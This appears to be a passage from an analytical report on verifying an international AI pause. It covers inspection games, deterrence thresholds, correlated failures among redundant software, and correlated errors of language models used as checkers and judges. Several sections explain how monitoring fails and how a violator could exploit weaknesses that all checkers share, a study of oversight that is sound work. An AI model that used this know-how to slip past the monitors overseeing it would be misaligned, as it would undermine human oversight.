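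Inspectors would still make five visits in ten periods on average, but about 5 percent of the time they would have to make eight or more, so they need spare capacity. A firm upper limit would bring back the old problem, because the state would notice when they had reached it. Independent draws protect just as well against a single violation, which escapes half the time either way, but less well against habitual cheating. Five violations would all escape one time in 32, compared with one time in 252 with a fixed total of five visits.

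In every game above, the state decides whether to cheat before it learns whether inspectors will come in that period. If it learns first, randomising the visits is useless, because the state can wait for a period without one and cheat then. It is certain to find such a period if there are five visits in ten periods, or even nine.

The order can also work in the inspectors' favour. Suppose the state must hand over a sealed record of its activities at the end of each period and can't alter it afterwards. After the tenth period, inspectors draw five of the ten records at random and open them. The state has no visits to count while it is deciding, and every period has the same chance of inspection, so the game is equivalent to the one with fixed plans. At a penalty equal to the gain, the state's expected gain is zero instead of 0.20.

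Selective cheating stops being an advantage if the violator has to commit to a record before anyone draws the sample, and if every part of the record can still be selected. Aumann and Lindell's protocol also relies on commitment before sampling, and the hashes in Cankaya's design for data centers would serve as that commitment.

Sealed records also help when one violation takes a long time. If a forbidden activity lasts for three of the ten periods and leaves evidence in each of those three records, inspectors who sample five records at random miss it 8.3 percent of the time, the same rate as for three separate violations.

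Sampling after commitment can only find what the record contains. Dresher warned in 1962 that a violator may tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample, as a state does when it leaves an activity out of its records. A state can also falsify entries. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat the verification of reported data as a separate game because the inspected side can manipulate the data to hide what it did. The sample must also be unpredictable, or the state will time its violation to avoid the periods it expects inspectors to check.

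Inspectors can draw a few records after every period and leave unopened older ones in the pool, so they don't have to wait until after the tenth period to find an early violation. Records from past periods can then still be checked, as long as the inspectors don't have a fixed number of draws that the state can see being used up.

### What the models leave out

The assumption in these games that most favors inspectors is that a visit always reveals a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger extend Dresher's game to inspectors who have a fixed probability of missing a violation during a visit. Suppose they miss half, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from escaping detection. Cheating during a visit then has an expected gain of zero. With ten periods and five visits, the state's expected gain rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and a single violation escapes detection 75 percent of the time. Even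 visits in all ten periods would only reduce the expected gain to zero. If inspectors miss more than half, the state has no reason to comply even with a visit in every period. It will cheat for certain, and it does best to pick the period at random.

False alarms are harder to model. When the state can observe the visits and inspectors may wrongly accuse it, Avenhaus and Krieger have a solution only for a single visit. In the other models, the game can end at the first detection with no dispute about whether it was genuine.

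The advice to inspectors depends on the assumption that the game ends at the first detection. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm with truckloads of toxic waste, which it can dump in a river or dispose of legally at a cost. If inspectors catch it dumping, it pays a penalty and can dump again. Suppose there are 20 days and a single inspection, and legal disposal costs half as much as being caught. If the firm has a load for every day, the inspectors should visit on the first day with probability 1/2. If it has just one load, that probability falls to 1/21, because after an early visit the firm can dump its load without being caught. So in this game the best schedule depends on how often the firm can cheat. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider von Stengel's version, which ends at the first detection, a better model of arms control.

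Whether arms control works that way depends on what other governments do after they detect a violation. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, another RAND memorandum, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He looked for those consequences in world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, and military measures to restore the balance or go beyond it. The games reduce these consequences to a single number, b, which both sides know in advance. In practice, a state considering cheating has to guess how the others will respond, and they may not know themselves until they detect a violation.

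## Deterrence when one success wins a large prize

If a state needs only one violation to win the prize, the size of the penalty relative to the prize determines how likely detection must be to deter the state.

Let G be what the state gains from an undetected violation and L what it loses if inspectors catch it, both measured against continued compliance. If the probability of detection is ε, one violation is worth, on average,

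(1 − ε)G − εL

A state that cares only about the average outcome has no reason to cheat when

εL ≥ (1 − ε)G

With an even chance of detection, the loss must be at least as large as the gain. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the loss must be at least nine times the gain, and if they catch nine in ten, a ninth of the gain is enough. Solving the condition for ε gives the lowest detection probability that deters:

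ε ≥ G/(G + L)

Deterring a state requires a 75 percent chance of detection when the prize is three times the loss from being caught, 95 percent when it is 19 times the loss, and 99 percent when it is 99 times the loss.

### Cheating until caught

A state that cheats in every round will almost certainly be detected eventually. Whether this deters it more than the risk of detection in a single round depends on what happens to the gains from cheating.

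Suppose that gains from successive violations add up, and that the state keeps them after inspectors catch it. Write V for the value of a plan to cheat in every round until then. In the first round the state loses L with probability ε. Otherwise it gains G and is back where it started, with the same plan still ahead of it. So

V = (1 − ε)(G + V) − εL

and therefore

V = [(1 − ε)G − εL]/ε

The numerator is the value of cheating once. Dividing it by ε, which is positive, doesn't change its sign, so cheating until caught has positive value exactly when a single violation does. If the gain is twice the loss L and the chance of detection is 50 percent, one violation is worth half of L, and cheating until caught is worth all of L, even though detection is certain in the end.

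The state suffers the loss L only once, when it is caught. Before that, it collects the gain G an average of (1 − ε)/ε times, where ε is the probability of detection in each round. If ε is 10 percent, the state averages nine gains for one loss. A 99.9 percent chance of detection over ten rounds therefore gives this state no more reason to comply than the odds in a single round already do.

The result changes if detection also costs the state everything it gained earlier. After n undetected violations, another attempt is worth

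(1 − ε)G − ε(L + nG)

because the state now puts its past gains at risk as well. It should stop once n reaches (1 − ε)/ε − L/G. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a loss equal to the gain from one violation, it stops after eight violations. With a 50 percent chance and no penalty beyond the confiscation, it stops after one.

Confiscation can thus restrain a habitual cheater, but it does not deter a first violation, because the state has no earlier gains to lose. It would deter a state that needs only one violation if other governments could later undo the gain, but then the violation would not be decisive.

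### Prizes that take several steps

Compounding does deter when the state gets nothing until it has completed several violations without detection. If the prize takes k steps, and each step meets an independent check, the state succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k. Cheating then pays only if

G/L > 1/(1 − ε)^k − 1

For one step at ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, as before. For ten steps it is 1,023, so the prize would have to be worth more than a thousand times the loss.

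The checks protect much less if they share a weakness. The last column of the table shows the earlier case, with a 20 percent chance that one method defeats every check and a single check still detecting half of all violations on average.

| Steps needed | Independent checks, ε = 50% | Independent checks, ε = 10% | ε = 50% on average, with a 20% chance of a method that defeats every check |
|---|---|---|---|
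| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.37 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.69 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

*Largest prize, as a multiple of the loss L, that fails to tempt the state.*

With the common failure, the state's chance of success never falls below one in five, however many steps the violation takes. A prize worth more than four times the loss is therefore always enough to tempt the state.

Deterrence depends on how many steps a state still has to take. Suppose that the checks are independent, ε is 50 percent and the prize is worth 100 times the loss. A state with seven steps left has no reason to start, because only a prize worth more than 127 times the loss would justify the risk. With six steps left, the threshold falls to 63 times the loss, so the state will go ahead. A treaty that allows the first four of ten steps, or that begins after a state has already taken them, leaves only six and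 so gives up the protection that all ten would have provided.

Whether an AI treaty can rely on this effect depends on how many separately detectable acts a state must take to build a dangerous model. If the state needs only one long training run, several checks may still cover it, and ε should be the probability that at least one of them detects the run.

### When the penalty shrinks as the prize grows

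A decisive violation raises the prize, G, and may also lower the penalty, L. Other governments can withdraw trade or security guarantees, or even go to war, but they can do only limited harm and will accept only limited harm to themselves in doing it. The threat deters only if the chance of escape is below L/(G + L). Once L has reached its maximum, each doubling of a large G roughly halves that threshold.

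The threat of punishment may also lack credibility. Once a violation has succeeded, punishment can no longer prevent it, and the violator may have become strong enough to retaliate. A government that expects its rivals to hold back for these reasons will discount their threats.

Detection protects the other side only if it comes within the response window, the period after a violation starts when detecting it still helps. Nuclear inspectors work to timeliness goals for a similar reason. In the inequality, ε should therefore count only detection within this window. Later detection can at most reduce G by whatever punishment is still possible.

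### One weapon among twelve million containers

A terrorist group that smuggles a nuclear bomb into a port needs to succeed only once. Fear of such an attack led to demands that the United States inspect every shipping container bound for its ports. Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, used a game-theoretic model and public data to examine whether inspecting only some containers could deter an attempt. They found that partial inspection may be enough if the defender can credibly threaten severe retaliation, but that 100 percent inspection is likely to be necessary otherwise. They concluded that the diplomatic stance on retaliation may matter more than the percentage of containers inspected.

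Their model treats an attempt as a gamble of the kind described above. The attacker values each dollar of damage at one dollar, and the best estimate of the damage is $3 trillion. The attempt itself would cost the attacker between $500 million and $1 billion. Retaliation would cost the attacker $2.98 trillion after a successful attack and either nothing or $50 billion after a foiled one. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, a reply by Shan and Zhuang (2014), gives these figures and the formula for the required level of inspection.

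Taking the higher cost for the attempt, and $50 billion where the attacker expects retaliation after a failure, the formula gives these results:

| Retaliation the attacker expects | Gain from success (G) | Loss from failure (L) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After success or failure | $19 billion | $51 billion | 27% |
| Only after success | $19 billion | $1 billion | 95% |
| Only after failure | $2,999 billion | $51 billion | 98.3% |
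| None | $2,999 billion | $1 billion | 99.97% |

If an inspection finds 90 percent of bombs in the containers it checks, 27 percent detection requires inspecting about 30 percent of containers at random. In the other three rows, deterrence requires more than 90 percent detection, so even inspecting every container would not deter the attacker.

Full inspection might still be worth the money. At the best estimate of $30 per container, inspecting all 12 million would cost $360 million and stop nine in ten attempts. But its value would come from stopping attacks rather than deterring them, because the attacker would still have reason to try.

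Shan and Zhuang objected that the original model assumed the defender would carry out its threats. They added a third stage, in which the defender decides after the attempt whether to retaliate. It retaliates only if doing so would harm it less than the combined loss of reputation from breaking its word and of the public approval it would gain by keeping it. If the threat to answer a successful attack is not credible, the inspection rate they calculate is always 100 percent. As a remedy, they mention that the defender could bind itself in advance, so that backing down would be worse for it than retaliating.

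The broad conclusion of Haphuriwat and colleagues is probably sound, and they report that it holds when they vary individual parameters. The exact share of containers is far less certain because G is the small difference between two very large numbers. If retaliation cost the attacker $2.9 trillion instead of $2.98 trillion, the detection probability needed in the first row would rise from 27 to 66 percent. If it cost slightly more than $2.999 trillion, the attacker would not attack even with no inspections. Estimates of this cost run from $500 billion to $10 trillion.

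The container model also favors the defender in one respect. The United States could still retaliate after losing a city, but a state that falls behind a rival with much more capable AI may no longer be able to.

### A pause with a shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agreement between two rival powers to pause advanced AI development. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wrote the paper partly as a test for "Plan A", a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Under that plan, the United States and China would halt development for five years while inspectors count chips and audit data centers.

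Gan's main example is a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each country either pauses or secretly goes on developing. Its payoffs are:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers are based on assumed values and risks. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of a catastrophe from AI is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that develops AI while the other pauses can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

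Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both then get a payoff of 1.0, although a joint pause would give each of them 2.5.

Monitoring changes this by producing findings, which arrive at random at an average rate of m per month while a country cheats. If the first finding comes within the response window, the other country restarts its own program and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is

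1 − e^(−mw)

This is the compounding formula for continuous checks. Dividing the window into n short intervals, each with a detection chance of mw/n, gives an escape probability of (1 − mw/n)^n, which approaches e^(−mw) as n grows. Each check is a chance to detect the same violation, so a longer window gives more chances to detect it.

Gan next calculates the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating. Compared with complying, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. By the inequality from the start of this section, deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. The follower's secret program would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so monitoring must produce at least 0.032 findings per month, an average wait of 31 months for a finding.

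There is also a limit to how much monitoring the countries will accept. In the example, monitoring at a rate of m findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a country will not sign if this loss exceeds the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. The highest acceptable rate is therefore 0.056 findings per month. An agreement is possible only if the rate needed for deterrence is below this limit, which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months.

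The window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Their models stay frozen, but they keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and overtakes the leader sooner. If the follower starts its program a year into the pause, it needs 8.61 months to overtake the leader instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it needs 5.74 months. The window drops below the required 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

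A fixed standard for prompt detection would therefore become too slow as the pause goes on. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would find it in time at the start of the pause, but too late a year into it. If the leader also needs two months to restart its program, the agreement is viable only until month 10.9.

### Deterrence without assurance

At the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's example, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement deters because cheating would leave the country no better off on average, but it gives little assurance that a violation would fail.

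The 68 percent chance of success matters because deterrence can fail. A government may misjudge the odds, value the prize more than its rivals suppose, or have a leader who likes to gamble. If there is a 10 percent chance that a country attempts a breakout despite the incentives, the overall chance of a successful breakout is 6.8 percent. With 95 percent detection, it would be 0.5 percent.

The two standards require different amounts of monitoring. To keep the chance that a breakout succeeds below a tolerated level β, Gan requires

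m ≥ ln(1/β)/w

For a tolerated level of 5 percent and a window of 12 months, this comes to 0.25 findings per month, nearly eight times the rate needed for deterrence. It would cost each country 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the pause. At the most that both would pay, a breakout still succeeds 51 percent of the time, even at the start. The odds get worse as the window shrinks:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Findings per month needed to hold success to 5% | Chance of success at the most both would pay |
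|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.25 | 51% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 0.35 | 62% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.42 | 67% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.52 | 73% |

Monitoring would have to become much cheaper to close this gap. With the same payoffs, the cost per unit would have to fall from 27 to 6 for the two countries to afford enough monitoring to hold the success rate to 5 percent at the start of the pause, and to below 3 after two years. Extending deterrence alone requires a much smaller reduction. Gan finds that halving the cost keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8, close to the end of the pause. At the original cost, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 if the two countries also carry out the same safety research and verify it, because this makes a pause more valuable to both.

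When the prize G is 19 times L, deterrence requires a 95 percent chance of detection, and the gap between the two standards disappears. In Gan's example, G is less than half of L, so a modest chance of detection is enough to deter.

### How far the example can be trusted

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, but the results depend heavily on them. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4, deterrence would require 50 percent detection, and the agreement would last until about month 11. The larger prize would also make both countries willing to pay more for monitoring, without which the agreement would end even earlier.

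The loss from detection also grows with the prize, because a country that complies keeps half of strategic control, while one that races has the same share but a greater risk of catastrophe. The detection probability needed for deterrence therefore never exceeds 70 percent, however much control is worth. This limit is reasonable if a timely finding puts the two countries back on an equal footing. If the violator keeps part of its head start, or if punishment is capped, the required probability can approach 100 percent.

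The threat to restart must be credible, which is the same difficulty that Shan and Zhuang found with retaliation. Under the chosen payoffs, a country that discovers a breakout will restart, because it recovers 1.2 in strategic value and loses 0.8 through extra development and danger. But the scenario from which Gan took the speed of AI progress is far more dangerous, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout until 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have made the threat credible. The agreement is then viable until month 10.4. When Gan instead assumes a 28 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

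It is also doubtful that overtaking a paused leader would be decisive. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage of development first, in month 39.6. The example therefore applies only if even a temporary lead is worth a great deal, perhaps because a country could use it before the other recovers.

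The dates also depend on how fast computing power grows. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports slower growth worldwide in its *Data Insights* series. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to an estimate from November 2026, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. The largest developers' computing power has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which matches Gan's assumption.

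Slower growth in computing power would give an agreement more time. Gan provides a formula for two equally capable rivals, assuming a breakout is decisive once it covers the progress a full-speed program makes in its first 12 months. If computing power doubles every six months, the agreement is viable until month 12.4. If it doubles every nine months, the formula gives about month 17. The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would stop the shrinking. Gan's model takes the growth as given, although a pause might well change how much countries invest.

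The follower's share of that computing power may be a larger problem. Gan's follower learns most of what it knows from the leader, and does its own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. The two countries in the model are generic, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power would do its own research 37 percent as fast. In Gan's results, with the same six-month lag, the agreement ends at month 8.0 if the follower's own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's and at month 2.5 if it is 42 percent as fast, so the date for this follower would lie in between.

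Finally, the model assumes that every finding is true. A false finding would send two honest countries back into a race. If inspectors produced false findings at a tenth of the initial rate at which they would detect a real breakout, the chance of at least one over a 36-month pause would be about 11 percent. At half the initial detection rate, it would be 44 percent. Gan leaves false findings out but notes that they could make an agreement harder to reach.

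The detection formula also assumes that each month's chance of detection is independent of earlier failures. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that the violator can hide its program from every form of monitoring. Deterrence would still be possible, but it would take about a third more monitoring, and the agreement would end at around month 10 instead of month 18.9. The chance of a successful breakout would never fall below 20 percent, so no amount of monitoring could hold it to 5 percent.

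## Experiments on whether separate checkers miss the same things

The 20 percent chance that one method defeats every check was an invented figure. In actual measurements, software engineers and AI researchers have found that checkers from separate teams or companies fail on the same case far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

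N-version programming relies on independent failures, much as layered inspection does. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If failures are independent, two versions will rarely be wrong on the same input. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

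Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested statistically whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program, part of a simple antimissile system, read radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that testing would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

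The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Given the individual failure rates, independence predicts about 127 inputs on which two or more versions fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. The actual number was 1,255. Applying the same formula to groups of different sizes shows where the excess lies:

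| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three | 0.5 | 343 |
| Four or more | less than 0.01 | 361 |

Assuming that checkers fail independently underestimates the double failures by a factor of four and the triple failures by a factor of several hundred. The error therefore grows with the number of checkers an inspectorate relies on.

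Shared teachers do not fully explain the students' shared errors, because versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. By chance, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests may remove individual slips and leave the misconceptions that people share. They doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

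### The dispute and its outcome

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the problem was small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers' working methods were casual. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

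In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures were statistically independent. A NASA study, whose team included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test this and also rejected independence. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's.

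That is one side's account of the dispute, but a later review supports it on the main point. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, conclude that separate versions can't be assumed to fail independently, although using them does bring some gain in reliability. Knight and Leveson's programs show both the gain and the lack of independence. Majority votes among three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the votes would have failed on about one input in a million.

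### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their builders never meet. Write θ(x) for the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

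E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Two programs picked at random fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. As with the sensors of unknown quality, the excess is a variance, here the variance in difficulty across inputs. Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest fifth of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average program then fails on 10 percent of inputs. Independence predicts joint failures on 1 percent of inputs, but the true figure is 5 percent.

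### Shared errors among AI models

AI models now work as checkers too, and they would do some of the inspecting in Cankaya's design for data centers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On the second, which had more answer options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors were again correlated.

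*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, similarly reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

These rates show that models share misconceptions, but they don't give the chance that two checkers both miss a violation, because they are calculated only from questions that both models got wrong. Two inspectors who answer yes or no will always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure for inspection is how often both are wrong.

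Using better models may not make checkers more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure of similarity is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and one when the two always agree. They also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders favored models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

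The trend may depend on the task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, and the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. But on average, 66 percent of pairs of programs still failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and majority voting among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

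Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

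Choosing checkers from different developers is an obvious remedy, but a weak one by itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their individual error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 models from five families. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another, the share was slightly higher across families. The formula shows why the gain is small. Two checks that each miss half of all violations would both miss 25 percent under independence, 34 percent at a correlation of 0.36 and 31.5 percent at 0.26.

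With more than two checkers, even the correlations between all the pairs are not enough to work out how often every checker fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2 percent), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but the triple failures of 1986 support the same conclusion. An inspectorate should therefore measure directly how often all its checks fail together.

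### What nine checkers are worth

A measured joint failure rate can be turned into an effective number of checks, meaning the number of independent checks that would all miss equally often. If one check misses with probability q and all the checks together miss with probability J, the effective number m satisfies q^m = J, so

m = ln J / ln q

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides suitable data. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models were wrong 32.5 percent of the time on average, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs. So

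m = ln 0.051 / ln 0.325 ≈ 2.6

Nine independent judges with this error rate would all be wrong in about one case in 25,000. If violations were as hard to recognize as these sentence pairs, the nine checkers would detect 94.9 percent of them, while independent checkers would detect 99.996 percent. By the deterrence condition for a single violation, a 94.9 percent chance of detection would deter a state whose prize is up to about 19 times its loss from being caught. With independent checkers, the prize could be almost 25,000 times the loss.

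Kohli uses a different formula, based on the average correlation between pairs, and gets 2.2 effective votes. That figure describes the panel's value in a majority vote, whereas an inspectorate may act on a single alarm. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, which was worse than the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. An inspectorate that acted on any one checker's alarm would benefit from this, but it would also have more false alarms.

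The value of 2.6 depends on the setting. People often disagree about the sentences Kohli used, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli's own measure stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other tasks, and enlarging the panel from five judges to nine raised it only from 1.96 to 2.18.

### Accidental errors and deliberate violations

The experiments suggest that assigning treaty inspections to separate teams does not by itself make the checks independent. Two inspectorates that analyze the same records in the same way will probably find the same cases difficult. The experiments are less informative about checks of different kinds. A power sensor and a whistleblower have less in common than two language models, so the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose may well be worth more than 2.6 independent checks, but none of these studies tested such a combination.

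The average results of these experiments probably also understate the danger from a determined state. The programmers and models made their errors on inputs that nobody had selected to defeat them, while a state would look for shared weaknesses on purpose. In the example with Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two checkers both miss a randomly drawn case 5 percent of the time, but a violator who knew which cases were hard would escape both 25 percent of the time. All nine of Kohli's judges failed on the same 51 sentence pairs, so the panel offered no protection there. Nogueira and colleagues also found more overlap on extreme inputs, where 72 percent of pairs of checkers failed together more often than chance would explain. A state would still have to find such a weakness without giving itself away.

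Inspectors can also search for weaknesses that their checks share. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers analyze how components could fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. An inspectorate could likewise stage mock violations and record which ones every check misses.

Such trials can reveal a common failure much more easily than they can rule one out. To be 95 percent confident that all the checks together miss fewer than one violation in 1,000, inspectors would need about 3,000 independent trials without a joint miss. That many trials may be feasible for software, but hardly for site visits. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low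 failure rates that life-critical systems require. Even a long run of successes would cover only the kinds of violation that the inspectors had thought of.

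## How people and firms behave when inspection is intermittent

In the inspection games, a violator knows the odds of detection and weighs them correctly. Most people learn such odds by breaking rules and sometimes getting caught, and in experiments their behavior differs from the models' predictions in fairly regular ways.

### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, found that people respond more to frequent small fines than to rare large ones with the same average cost. For example, a 25 percent chance of a $20 fine and a 5 percent chance of a $100 fine both cost a violator $5 on average.

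The four studies had 816 participants in total, some of them students and others from an online recruitment service. *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (American Technion Society, 2021) describes a task in which participants had many opportunities to earn more money by reporting a false result. At first nobody checked the reports. Then the experimenters announced that they would check a random sample and fine participants for each false answer they found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines and another faced rare checks with large ones, at the same average cost.

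Frequent checks reduced cheating more, especially among participants who had cheated a lot before the checks began. The advantage persisted when participants knew the size of the fine in advance. It was greater when inspections were rarer and disappeared at moderate inspection rates.

The usual explanation is that people decide by recalling a few similar occasions and how those turned out. Suppose a person remembers five past violations. If each had a 5 percent chance of being checked, there is a 77 percent chance that none led to a fine, so a large fine usually has no influence on the next decision. That probability falls to 24 percent if the chance of a check is 25 percent, and to 3 percent if it is 50 percent, which may be why further increases in inspection frequency stop helping.

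In other experiments, one participant plays the inspector. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) studied a game in which inspections cost money. Theory predicts that fines for cheating reduce cheating, while bonuses for compliance increase it, because inspectors who must pay a bonus whenever they find compliance have less reason to inspect, which makes cheating safer. In the experiment, fines reduced cheating as predicted. *Bankers, beware*, a briefing by Nosenzo and colleagues on an earlier version with employers and workers, reports that bonuses did not make workers try harder, and that employers and workers together earned 19 percent more under fines.

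However, people respond to incentives less sharply than the models assume. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups with different inspection odds and fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them complying. Compliance changed with the odds and fines, but less abruptly than the theory predicted. A detection probability just above the calculated threshold will therefore fail to deter some violators, while others will be deterred even slightly below it.

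### A choice made once

A government considering a single decisive violation has no series of earlier attempts to learn from, so it has to judge the odds from descriptions and estimates. *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making* describes how people give rare events too much weight in one-time risky choices, and too little when they choose repeatedly and see the results. In an experiment cited in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, 83 percent of participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, even though the average loss is the same.

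Teodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that severe punishment has been more effective in experiments where people choose only once, from a description of the options. Their result is therefore useful for traffic policing but is weak evidence about a treaty violation that a state needs to commit only once. A small chance of a severe penalty might deter such a state more than the average penalty suggests.

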